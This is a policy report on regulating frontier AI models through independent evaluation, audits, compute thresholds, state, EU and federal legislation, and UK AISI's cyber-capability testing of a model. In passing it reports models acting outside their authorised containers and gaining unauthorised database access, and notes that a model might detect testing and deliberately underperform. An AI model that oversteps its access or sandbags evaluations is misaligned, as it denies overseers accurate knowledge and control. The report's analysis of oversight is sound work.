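# Regulating frontier AI models through independent evaluation, developer audits and proportionate safety requirements

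## What the proposals are and the terms they use

A handful of companies train the most capable AI models and still make most of the decisions about how to test and guard them and when to release them. Legislators, research institutes, advocacy groups and the companies themselves have drafted proposals to govern these decisions with published rules. The proposals differ a good deal in strictness, but most draw on the same five measures: independent tests of what a model can do, audits of how its developer works, safety requirements that rise with risk, identity checks on people who want sensitive capabilities, and public criteria for authorising or suspending access.

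### Frontier models and how they reach users

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time, so a model stops being frontier as better ones appear. The developer is the company that trains the model and controls its release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as frontier while its performance on a broad set of general tests is no more than a year behind the best. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier models as highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety. The definition uses "could" because many of the paper's proposed rules would apply before anyone knows whether a given model is dangerous.

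A company can't tell from either definition, before it has trained anything, whether the rules will cover it, so drafters often use size instead. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, would cover companies that train models using more than 10²⁵ elementary calculations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The choice remains unsettled, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares existing frameworks, finds that they agree more on methods than on what to govern.

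Most people use a frontier model as a hosted service. It runs on computers the developer controls, and users send it requests through a chatbot or other companies' software. The developer can watch for abuse, change the filters quickly and cut off a customer. Some developers instead let anyone download the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has the weights can run the model privately and retrain it, and nobody can recall the copies. Weights can spread this way even when the developer limits who receives them. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, but Anderljung and colleagues recount that users had posted them on several websites within a week. Outsiders see the least of internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff use a model before its release or without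 releasing it.

How a model is released matters for the rules. A suspension order can quickly end a hosted service but does almost nothing about weights stored on thousands of private machines. Brundage and colleagues design their audits for models whose weights stay private, and say that only part of the scheme applies to models whose weights are released. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is more ambitious. He suggests in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that testing before release could apply to open and closed frontier models from any country.

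### The risks the rules address

The proposals concentrate on severe harm and leave most problems with AI to other laws. The most familiar danger is misuse, in which a model helps someone break into computer systems or make a biological or chemical weapon. Another is theft, because anyone who copies a model's weights gets its capabilities and can remove its safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the chance or harm of misuse, theft or unintended behaviour. The model may also act in ways that nobody intended, such as pursuing the wrong goal or leaving the computing environment that its operators set up for it. Anthropic adds automated AI research to its list, which it says could speed up or amplify the other dangers. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors look at social effects, such as addiction to AI, which Anthropic's list omits.

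Much of this was forecast in 2023. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and others (2026), describes risks that have since become "serious, documented concerns": models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Some of the evidence stays inside the companies. US Representative Casar (2026) complained in a September letter that Anthropic had not answered a question about how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised container, the closed-off environment assigned to it.

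### The five measures

| Measure | Question | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | What can the model do? | Test results, especially for dangerous areas such as hacking and biology |
| Process audit | Does the developer do what it says? | A report on how the developer trains, tests, secures and governs its models |
| Safety requirements that rise with risk | What protection is enough? | A set of safeguards for each level of capability |
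| Identified access | Who is using the capability, and for what? | Verified users with access to sensitive functions |
| Criteria for authorisation and suspension | Who decides on access, and by what test? | A decision to allow, restrict or stop access |

The measures depend on one another, because requirements can rise with risk only if somebody measures the risk, and nobody has to act on a test result unless a rule requires it. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, already includes the principle that risk assessment and mitigation should be proportionate to the risks. Identified access is also in use. According to Tech Jack Solutions, a website that covers AI compliance, Anthropic restricted its Mythos 5 model to vetted organisations and released Fable 5 with automatic filters that screen its use in real time.

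*The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* sets out a minimum of four elements: a safety standard, an independent audit before release, power to block a release that fails, and incident reports afterwards. Developers disagree about the power to block. Anthropic wants some authority to be able to block or deter the release of models that pose significant catastrophic risks, and offers several designs, including one in which a government agency would have to go to court first. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises similar concerns about cyber offence, biological misuse and autonomous systems. But according to Tech Jack Solutions' *OpenAI's Federal AI Blueprint* (2026), the federal body it proposes could only assess models and recommend mitigations, not approve or block a release.

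### Evaluation, verification and audit

People use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, but the differences between them determine how much confidence a clean result justifies. Brundage and colleagues define evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models or of the organisations that run them. Verification is narrower and confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic examination, by a qualified party, of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to assure others that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The audits they propose include both evaluation and verification, and rely on deep access to non-public information.

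Suppose a developer states that a filter checks every request to its model for attempts to make a dangerous virus. An outside engineer verifies this claim by inspecting the servers and logs and confirming that the filter runs on every request. Testers then evaluate the filter by spending a week trying to get past it. They succeed one time in ten, which shows that the filter is weak even though the developer's claim is true. Neither verification nor evaluation would reveal that the developer's staff use the same model with the filter switched off, or that a manager cut the testing from six weeks to one to meet a launch date. Auditors who can read internal records and interview employees might find out both. Without test results, though, they could report that the developer followed its procedure but would not know whether the procedure works.

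Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of examining one component and drawing a conclusion about the whole. Avoiding this mistake is the main reason they want audits of companies as well as tests of models.

### One model from training to release

Suppose a company starts training a model that it expects to be the best in the world at programming. Safety requirements already apply, because someone could steal the weights long before release. Evaluators test the model during training and again at the end, and find that it can break into well-defended networks, which its predecessor could not do. This puts the model in a class with stricter requirements, so the company must add safeguards before releasing it, and perhaps before its own staff use it.

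Process auditors come at intervals rather than at one point in the sequence. Among many other things, they check that the version the company releases is the one the evaluators tested.

Authorisation comes shortly before release. Hassabis proposes that developers share a model for review up to 30 days ahead. The deciding body compares the results with published criteria. It might allow the release on condition that the public version refuses to write attack code. Identified access would then begin on release day, when a hospital's security team could prove its identity and use the model's full capability to look for weaknesses in the hospital's own network. If users later find a way around the safeguards, the published criteria determine whether a suspension order follows.

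### From building blocks to outside checks

Anderljung and colleagues made an early and influential proposal to regulate the development of frontier models. They were responding to three problems: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent harm from a model in wide use, and capabilities spread quickly through open release, imitation or theft. Rules for particular uses of AI, such as policing or power grids, would miss much of this because the danger can arise before a model reaches any of those uses. They therefore proposed a process for setting safety standards, visibility for regulators through registration, reporting and whistleblower protection, and a means of securing compliance, which could range from voluntary certification to fines or licensing. They thought self-regulation was a useful first step but probably not enough. They reserved licensing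 for the highest-risk activities and thought it might be excessive for the models of 2023.

Governments were slow to build any of this, and in the meantime developers adopted their own safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The testing organisation METR introduced the concept in 2023, and the first such policy appeared that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve policies provide for their own revision, but their other contents vary. Nine define capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven address elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability in a test.

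That last feature is the weak point, since the company that makes the promise can also rewrite it. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that over the past two years Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all weakened or sidestepped their own safety promises, and that no outside standard prevented it. ARI campaigns for binding rules, so it has reason to judge the companies harshly, but they can rewrite their promises whether or not its account is fair.

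In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also wanted independent scrutiny of frontier models before release. Anthropic then proposed giving outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own safety teams, and OpenAI said it would move in the same direction, according to Tecnología 21's *Anthropic propone abrir sus controles de IA a evaluadores externos* (2026). A week before that report, however, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) had reported that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute for testing. Evaluators can lose access when it depends on the developer's consent.

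### What "stable" means

Stable rules are rules that developers can read in advance and that apply equally to all of them. Anthropic says an agency should hold all covered models of equivalent capability to the same standards, and that no company should gain or lose for reasons unrelated to its models' capabilities and evaluation results. In the summer of 2026, by contrast, worries about hacking pushed US officials into what Axios called "improvised regulation", first over Anthropic's models and then over one of OpenAI's.

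The rules can still change, and Hassabis expects to update the tests perhaps every quarter. The process for changing them stays fixed, so a company learns of a new test from a published standard rather than from a phone call in launch week.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, promise both "clear rules of the road" and duties that vary with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Such a scheme makes equal treatment difficult, because two equally dangerous models could face different requirements if one company is smaller. There are decent reasons to spare small firms, but exempting them reduces safety.

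### The case for relying on promises and courts

Opponents hold that voluntary commitments and ordinary liability are enough. They argue that developers understand their systems better than any agency does, that a disaster would ruin a developer's business, and that people whom a model harms can sue. They add that a company can revise its own policy in a week, while a bad regulation may last for decades. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants rules modelled on aviation regulation, with mandatory testing and auditing and a power to block or reverse releases. The investor David Sacks replied that this would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, countered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.

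Anderljung and colleagues support regulation, but they warned that premature rules could entrench poor methods, burden safety research and strengthen the companies that already dominate. They also warned that a regulator without enough expertise could end up serving the industry it oversees.

The argument for relying on voluntary commitments has weakened, though. ARI (2026) and its allies wrote to the Senate in September that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The argument for relying on liability is stronger, and Anthropic would keep liability in place. Companies that complied with its proposed federal rules could still be sued under state law. But courts act after the harm is done, and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed what a company can pay. Insurers would normally price the risk beforehand, but Brundage and colleagues point out that some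 insurers exclude harm from AI altogether.

An objection that is harder to answer is that the testing and auditing methods are not ready. OpenAI's blueprint relies on severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits whose methods "do not yet exist", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) likewise calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to. Developers that test their own models have to use the same immature methods, so the objection does not justify self-regulation, but it does affect how fast regulation should proceed. Hassabis would keep review voluntary until the testing protocol is shown to work, then make it compulsory. ARI would have the government supply the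 independent checks from the start, and hand the work to approved private firms only if a healthy market for them develops.

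## Laws and bills that combine these measures, and whom they cover

California and the European Union already regulate frontier developers, although testing and auditing methods are still immature. New York will do so from 1 January 2027. The US Congress has passed nothing comparable, but its members have written at least five proposals since June 2026. The laws in force mainly require developers to publish and follow a safety plan, and the EU's rules add outside testing. The newest federal bills would also let the government block a model's release.

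### The laws already on the books

California's SB 53 covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations. It places stricter duties on "large" developers, those that also earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risk, protects its weights and works with third parties. Kodama and Chen's guide for staff at AI companies, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), explains that the developer must then follow its own framework and can be penalized up to $1 million for each violation.

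The law partly fixes the weakness of voluntary frameworks, since breaking a promise now costs money. But it lets the company decide most of what it promises, and the company can still weaken those promises.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Large developers send the office a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law protects staff who work on risk if they report evidence of a catastrophic danger to the authorities.

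New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours for incident reports instead of SB 53's 15 days and requires more detailed frameworks, but Kodama and Chen find the two otherwise much alike. California's governor vetoed an earlier and tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state legislators then moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly in response to the controversy over SB 1047. It cited the Californian and New York bills and a third in Michigan as examples.

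The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. Its safety requirements apply to any company that has used at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter. Meta declined to sign the Code, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements and may face more requests for information.

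Signatories to the Code must bring in qualified outside evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days before release. They should also have adequate access, which may include a version of the model with few of its guardrails. California has no equivalent. The Code also covers harmful manipulation, which SB 53 leaves out.

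The European Code and SB 53 differ on when a developer must report the theft of a frontier model's weights. If hackers copy the weights and nobody has yet been harmed, the Code gives the developer five days to report the breach. According to Kodama and Chen, SB 53 makes unauthorised access to weights a reportable incident only when it leads to death or injury, and the copies could have spread widely by then.

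Signatories have had to follow the Code since August 2025, but the European Commission was not due to begin enforcing the rules until August 2026, so compliance in the first year depended on the companies' goodwill. By December 2026 the Commission had held its enforcement powers for four months at most, too short a time to judge how strictly it will use them against companies that don't comply.

### From one discussion draft to three bills

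The federal effort began in earnest on 2 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It combined rules for frontier developers with provisions on the workforce, fraud and data centres, among other subjects. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would have given CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, a basis in statute and a director chosen by the Commerce Secretary. In return, the draft would have barred states from regulating AI development for three years.

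Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced the frontier rules as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and records that the House sent the bill to two committees on the day of its introduction, 23 July. Its duties accumulate as a company grows:

| Tier | Threshold | Duties added at this tier |
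|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | A public report with each new model released; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Registration; a binding safety framework; a yearly compliance audit; regular summaries of risk from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Continuing assessment by an independent verification organisation, with a report at least every six months |

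*Congress moves at tech pace* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that the top tier holds about five companies. Auditors would check each year whether a company had kept to its framework. An independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, would continually assess whether the framework itself was good enough.

The bill uses an unusual standard for whether a company manages catastrophic risk acceptably. A company meets it if its model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. A very useful model could therefore carry more risk than a less useful one, and the bill sets no limit in advance. Each day of a violation is fined separately, so a very large developer that refused an assessment for a year could owe $365 million.

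The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even one used only internally. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) announced a separate bill from the same day, which would require developers to keep the technical means to shut down their most powerful systems.

Congresswoman Lori Trahan's press release *What They're Saying* collects praise for the FRONTIER Act, including from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". A sponsor would naturally choose favorable quotes, but several of the people quoted, including Bullock, also wanted changes to the bill.

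Parshall, who directs the Canary Institute for AI Policy, liked the bill but found serious omissions. The drafters had dropped the June text's whistleblower protections, and they gave the new Under Secretary of Commerce who would run the system no budget, fixed term or subpoena power. Parshall concluded that the government would learn only what developers volunteered. That overstates the problem for the largest companies, because the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment of them at any time and read the unredacted reports and supporting material. The criticism is mostly right for companies below the top tier, because the Under Secretary could not order extra assessments of them and would depend largely on what they and their yearly auditors reported.

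Senators had begun separate talks by September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account of a possible deal between John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court, and states would lose some of their authority. The negotiators had not decided who would run the tests and had not published a text.

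*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals that had taken the lead by early December. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations of advanced models, and the government could block dangerous ones.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing system that requires approval before any advanced model is released. Schiff wrote in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, that placing truly independent monitors inside AI companies was among the most promising ideas he had heard. Both bills leave the testing to independent verification organisations.

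The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also make a company limit how fast its models' capabilities grew or keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this authority would be enough to ban fully automated AI research.

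They rank SAFE as the strongest of the three, which seems right from their description, but its timetable is a problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, companies would not have to comply with most of it until mid-2028.

### Two blueprints from outside Congress

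OpenAI's June blueprint is milder than any of the December bills because it includes no power to block a release. This is a shift for the company, which, according to CSIS, once openly advocated licensing for powerful frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology noted two practical difficulties with the blueprint. First, the assessment requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Second, the blueprint relies on liability for severe harm to enforce its other duties, but it states that liability as a single principle and does not set the legal standard.

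The institute also questioned the plan to build a market of private assessors from scratch. It suggested that the government might do the work faster and more independently, since there are roughly five frontier developers to examine. The August framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) likewise puts government checks first. In September, ARI and its allies told the Senate that the government should write the safety standards itself and that outsiders should examine models before both internal use and public release.

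The White House has acted without Congress. After an accord in September, its SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report.

The table compares the laws and proposals. A dash means that a measure does not appear in a proposal's text or its main summaries.

| Law or proposal | Capability evaluation | Process audit | Requirements that rise with risk | Identified access | Authorisation or suspension | Enforcer | Status, December 2026 |
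|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | By the developer | — | Developer writes its own, then must comply | — | — | California | In force |
| RAISE Act | By the developer | — | As SB 53, in more detail | — | — | New York | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code | Developer and outside evaluators | AI Office can request information | Yes, in proportion to risk | — | No approval before release | European Commission | In force; enforcement due from August 2026 |
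| Great American AI Act | CAISI oversees | Yes | Duties rise with revenue | — | — | Commerce Department | Discussion draft, June |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | Developer and third parties | Yearly; continuing for the largest | Duties rise with company size | Possible under an emergency order | Emergency suspension | Commerce; federal and state attorneys general | Introduced; sent to committee |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Verification organisations | Verification organisations | No binding federal standards | — | Power to block | Commerce Department | Proposed |
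| MONITOR Act | Verification organisations | — | — | — | Approval before release | Commerce Department | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Outside checks on the company's work | Government standards | — | Power to block; emergency orders | Commerce Department and CAISI | Discussion draft |
| OpenAI blueprint | CAISI and private assessors | Third-party audits | — | — | Recommendations only | CAISI | Company proposal |
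| ARI framework | Government at first | Mandatory and independent | Binding government standards | — | — | Federal government | Advocacy proposal |

Almost none of these laws and bills provide for identified access, although developers already practise it. The July FRONTIER Act comes closest, because an emergency order under it could restrict a model "with respect to particular persons or categories of persons". The Commerce Secretary could therefore, in principle, keep a dangerous model available to vetted hospitals and banks while blocking access for everyone else.

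### Coverage by training compute

All of these rules need a way to pick out the companies and models they apply to. The commonest is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. A developer can work this out before it starts, from two numbers that it has to choose anyway:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it trains on. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more operations when the training program works out how to adjust the weights.

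Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take an estimated 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 1.8 × 10²⁵, operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but less than a fifth of the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act. To reach 10²⁶ with the same data, the developer would need a model with about 1.1 trillion parameters.

The formula should count only the parameters a model uses for any one token, which in many large models are a fraction of the total. A model with a trillion parameters that uses 50 billion at a time would need 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations for the same 15 trillion tokens, which is below both thresholds. The formula also covers only a single pass of ordinary training, but developers now do a lot more training afterwards, for instance by having the model practise on problems and rewarding good answers. The FRONTIER Act counts this later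 training towards the total. Our 200-billion-parameter model would cross the American threshold if its developer used another 8.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train it further.

No version of the count includes the computing power used to run the finished model. A model that thinks for an hour, or works in a team of a thousand copies, may do things it could not do in one quick reply, even though its training compute is the same. Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, which passes on some of the ability at a fraction of the cost.

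A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. A capability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2028, so new models could have it while staying well below the American threshold. Cheaper computing creates the opposite error, because companies can afford larger training runs and more harmless models cross the threshold.

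The July FRONTIER Act would correct only the second of these errors. The Under Secretary would review the thresholds at least every two years, taking advances in efficiency into account, but could only raise them. Parshall instead favors a power to lower the compute threshold. It would be simpler to allow changes in both directions.

### Revenue, capability and the company as a whole

Revenue thresholds spare small firms and universities the cost of compliance, but they also exempt rich companies that sell nothing. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft applied a revenue floor of $50 million even to its basic category of frontier developer, whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify large frontier developers. Parshall called this gap the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence was valued at $32 billion and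 had almost nothing on its website.

The FRONTIER Act only partly fixes this, though Parshall believes it succeeded by removing the floor from the bottom tier and adding a test of AI spending to the upper ones. The upper tiers require both the spending and the revenue, so a company that had spent $20 billion on AI and earned nothing would stay in the bottom tier. It would have to publish a report only when it released a model. If it kept its models to itself, it would have to report critical incidents and would remain subject to emergency orders, but it would need no safety framework, audit or registration. Anthropic's proposal avoids this problem by requiring either the revenue or the research spending.

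Under SB 53, a company's size depends on the previous calendar year, so a company whose sales rise sharply in February does not count as large until the following January. The FRONTIER Act would add up the preceding 36 months and recalculate the total every month, so it should cover a fast-growing company sooner.

A law could instead apply to any model with dangerous abilities, whatever its size or its maker's income. The Senate negotiators seem to prefer something like this, since Stan reports that their bill would cover models with the most advanced capabilities. This approach has a strong advantage, because capability is what regulators care about. But a company could not tell before training whether the law applied, and one that tested its model carelessly could conclude in good faith that it was exempt.

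Which models a law covers also depends on whether it compares them with a fixed standard or with other models. A model that could break into hospital networks in 2026 could still do so in 2028, but by then it would be far behind the best models, and a law that covered only models near the frontier would no longer apply to it.

The EU AI Act applies its safety requirements to any company whose model crosses the compute threshold, but the AI Office can then exempt the company. The developer, which knows most about the model, has to make the case for an exemption. Under Article 51, the Commission can also designate a general-purpose model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

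Another option is to regulate the company rather than each model. The FRONTIER Act largely does this. Its auditors would examine a developer's internal controls and senior staff, and its verification organisations would look at governance and internal use. MONITOR is closer to regulating model by model, because it would require approval before each release. In Congresswoman Lori Trahan's collection of reactions, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment welcomed the chance for insight into "labs-as-entities and their internal deployments". A rule that applied only on release would miss a model that staff had already been using for months, as well as poor security that puts all the company's models at risk.

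Company-wide rules do little about a small firm that retrains a powerful model whose weights are public for hacking. A large company might also try to avoid them by moving its riskiest work into a subsidiary, though the FRONTIER Act addresses this by adding up the revenue and spending of affiliated companies.

Even under the FRONTIER Act, the company's duties apply to its frontier models, which must be large, general-purpose and trained on broad data. A specialised model trained only on biological data might be able to help design a virus, but it would not count even if one of the five largest developers had built it. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI have the same limit. Raising or lowering the compute threshold would not bring such a model under the rules, because the definition already excludes it.

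Compute is still the best first filter for the general-purpose models these laws target, mainly because developers have little room to dispute it, but it works badly as the only filter. American legislators would do well to follow the EU and let the regulator add dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold and exempt harmless ones that exceed it.

### Whether federal law should override the states

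Congress can pass a law that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules on the same subject. Pre-emption, as this is called, has been as contentious as any safety measure in the bills.

Supporters want one set of rules for products that companies sell in every state. According to Ripon Advance, the sponsors of the July FRONTIER Act presented its uniform standards for transparency, audits, incident reports and risk assessment as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulation. A developer has 15 days to report an incident in California but, from January, will have 72 hours to report the same incident in New York. Illinois also has a frontier law, SB 315, and each additional state can bring its own definitions and forms. One state could also end up setting national policy, because a developer can hardly train a separate model for California.

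So far, though, the differing state laws are not very burdensome. California's and New York's are very similar, and a company that meets New York's 72-hour reporting deadline also meets California's 15-day one. The strictest duties apply to companies with more than half a billion dollars in yearly revenue, which can afford a compliance department. The better argument for uniformity is that the laws of fifty states might diverge much further over the next ten years.

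Opponents mostly accept national standards but object to how much state authority they would displace. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that the June draft did not. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because it would override state AI laws so broadly. The preemption would have lasted three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026) and, according to DLA Piper, would have exempted laws of general application and rules about AI after deployment, such as those for companion chatbots. But it could have displaced all three state laws on frontier developers.

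The July bill narrowed the override of state law to transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. According to Parshall, it also exempted generally applicable state laws and those on protecting minors, companies that deploy AI and the states' own purchases of AI. Bullock's change of tone between the two texts suggests how much these changes mattered. The bill would still have overridden SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, and two technical objections remained that seem more serious than they sound.

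The federal bill would have given large developers a year after it became law to publish a safety framework. The first continuing assessment would have been due at least a year after the Commerce Department licensed a verification organisation that could take on a client. If the bill had overridden state laws immediately, California's requirements would have ended before any federal ones replaced them. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws in place until their federal replacements were ready.

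The other is about the courts. AI companies or their trade associations might challenge the federal disclosure duties, perhaps on free speech grounds. Parshall noticed that the July bill did not tie the override to those duties. If judges struck down the duties and left the override, developers would face neither federal nor state rules on these subjects. As Parshall says, adding one sentence could prevent this, and it is hard to see why anyone who supported the bill for its safety provisions would object.

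By December the sponsors had largely conceded, and none of the three leading proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Congresswoman Sara Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy adds that it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Her comment is a reminder that some Republicans dislike federal override for reasons unrelated to AI.

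A federal floor fixes the problem of weak federal rules but may win fewer votes, because any state can add to it and developers get much less uniformity. The July FRONTIER Act overrode state law and had three Republican sponsors. Trahan's revision does not override state law, and Obernolte has not yet rejoined as a sponsor, though the two are still talking. One possible compromise is to override a state's rule only where a federal rule on the same point is already in force and at least as strict. Companies would then have a single deadline for reporting a stolen model, for example, and no state would lose a protection before its replacement existed.

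## How outside evaluators test what a model can do

The December bills would let officials block a model or refuse to license it based largely on outside tests. Evaluators' most developed tests are for hacking, partly because a computer can check whether an attack worked. The tests they published in 2026 show how evaluators work and how much a result depends on testing choices that headlines rarely mention.

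### From a threat to a result

An evaluator starts by choosing a threat, since nobody can measure how dangerous a model is in general. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's AI testing and research body, wanted to know whether an attacker who already had some access to a company's network could direct a model to take over the rest. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes its tests of a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations.

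Next the evaluator turns the threat into tasks with a clear pass or fail. UK AISI's simplest tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, which the model passes if it retrieves a piece of text hidden in a vulnerable computer system. Each challenge tests one skill, but a real attack combines dozens of steps, so UK AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model has to attack from beginning to end. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from scouting a corporate network to controlling all of it. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

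The evaluator then needs access to the model, ideally both the version customers will use and one that does not refuse to hack. When a model refuses, the evaluator learns that a safeguard worked but not whether the model could have done the task.

Much of the skill in testing a model is elicitation, which means getting it to show what it can do. Evaluators connect the model to a program, often called a scaffold or harness, that runs its commands, returns the results and prompts it for the next step. Without one, a model can describe an attack but can't carry it out. Evaluators also try different instructions and let the model use many tokens. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and Mythos was still making progress near that limit, so a higher one would probably have raised its score. Evaluators can test more thoroughly by fine-tuning the model, or training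 it further on similar tasks. This is slow and requires deeper access, but a thief who had the weights could do the same.

Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Evaluators may have only a few weeks to test a model, while users have as long as they like after release. A model might also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. Reading the record of each attempt helps evaluators see why a model failed. Mythos at first failed UK AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary IT systems along the way. UK AISI sensibly did not conclude that Mythos was bad at attacking the equipment.

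A model's output varies by chance, so evaluators repeat each task. UK AISI gave Mythos five runs at the harder capture-the-flag challenges and ten at The Last Ones, a simulated network. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, and took over the whole network in three of its ten attempts.

Those figures are hard to interpret without a baseline. Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. This comparison is more informative than the count of complete takeovers because it also includes progress in the seven of ten attempts that fell short. The human baseline is weaker because the 20 hours is an estimate and UK AISI doesn't report timing anyone on the range.

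Finally, the evaluator reports the result and its limits. UK AISI noted that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The tests showed that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks, but not whether it could break into well-defended ones.

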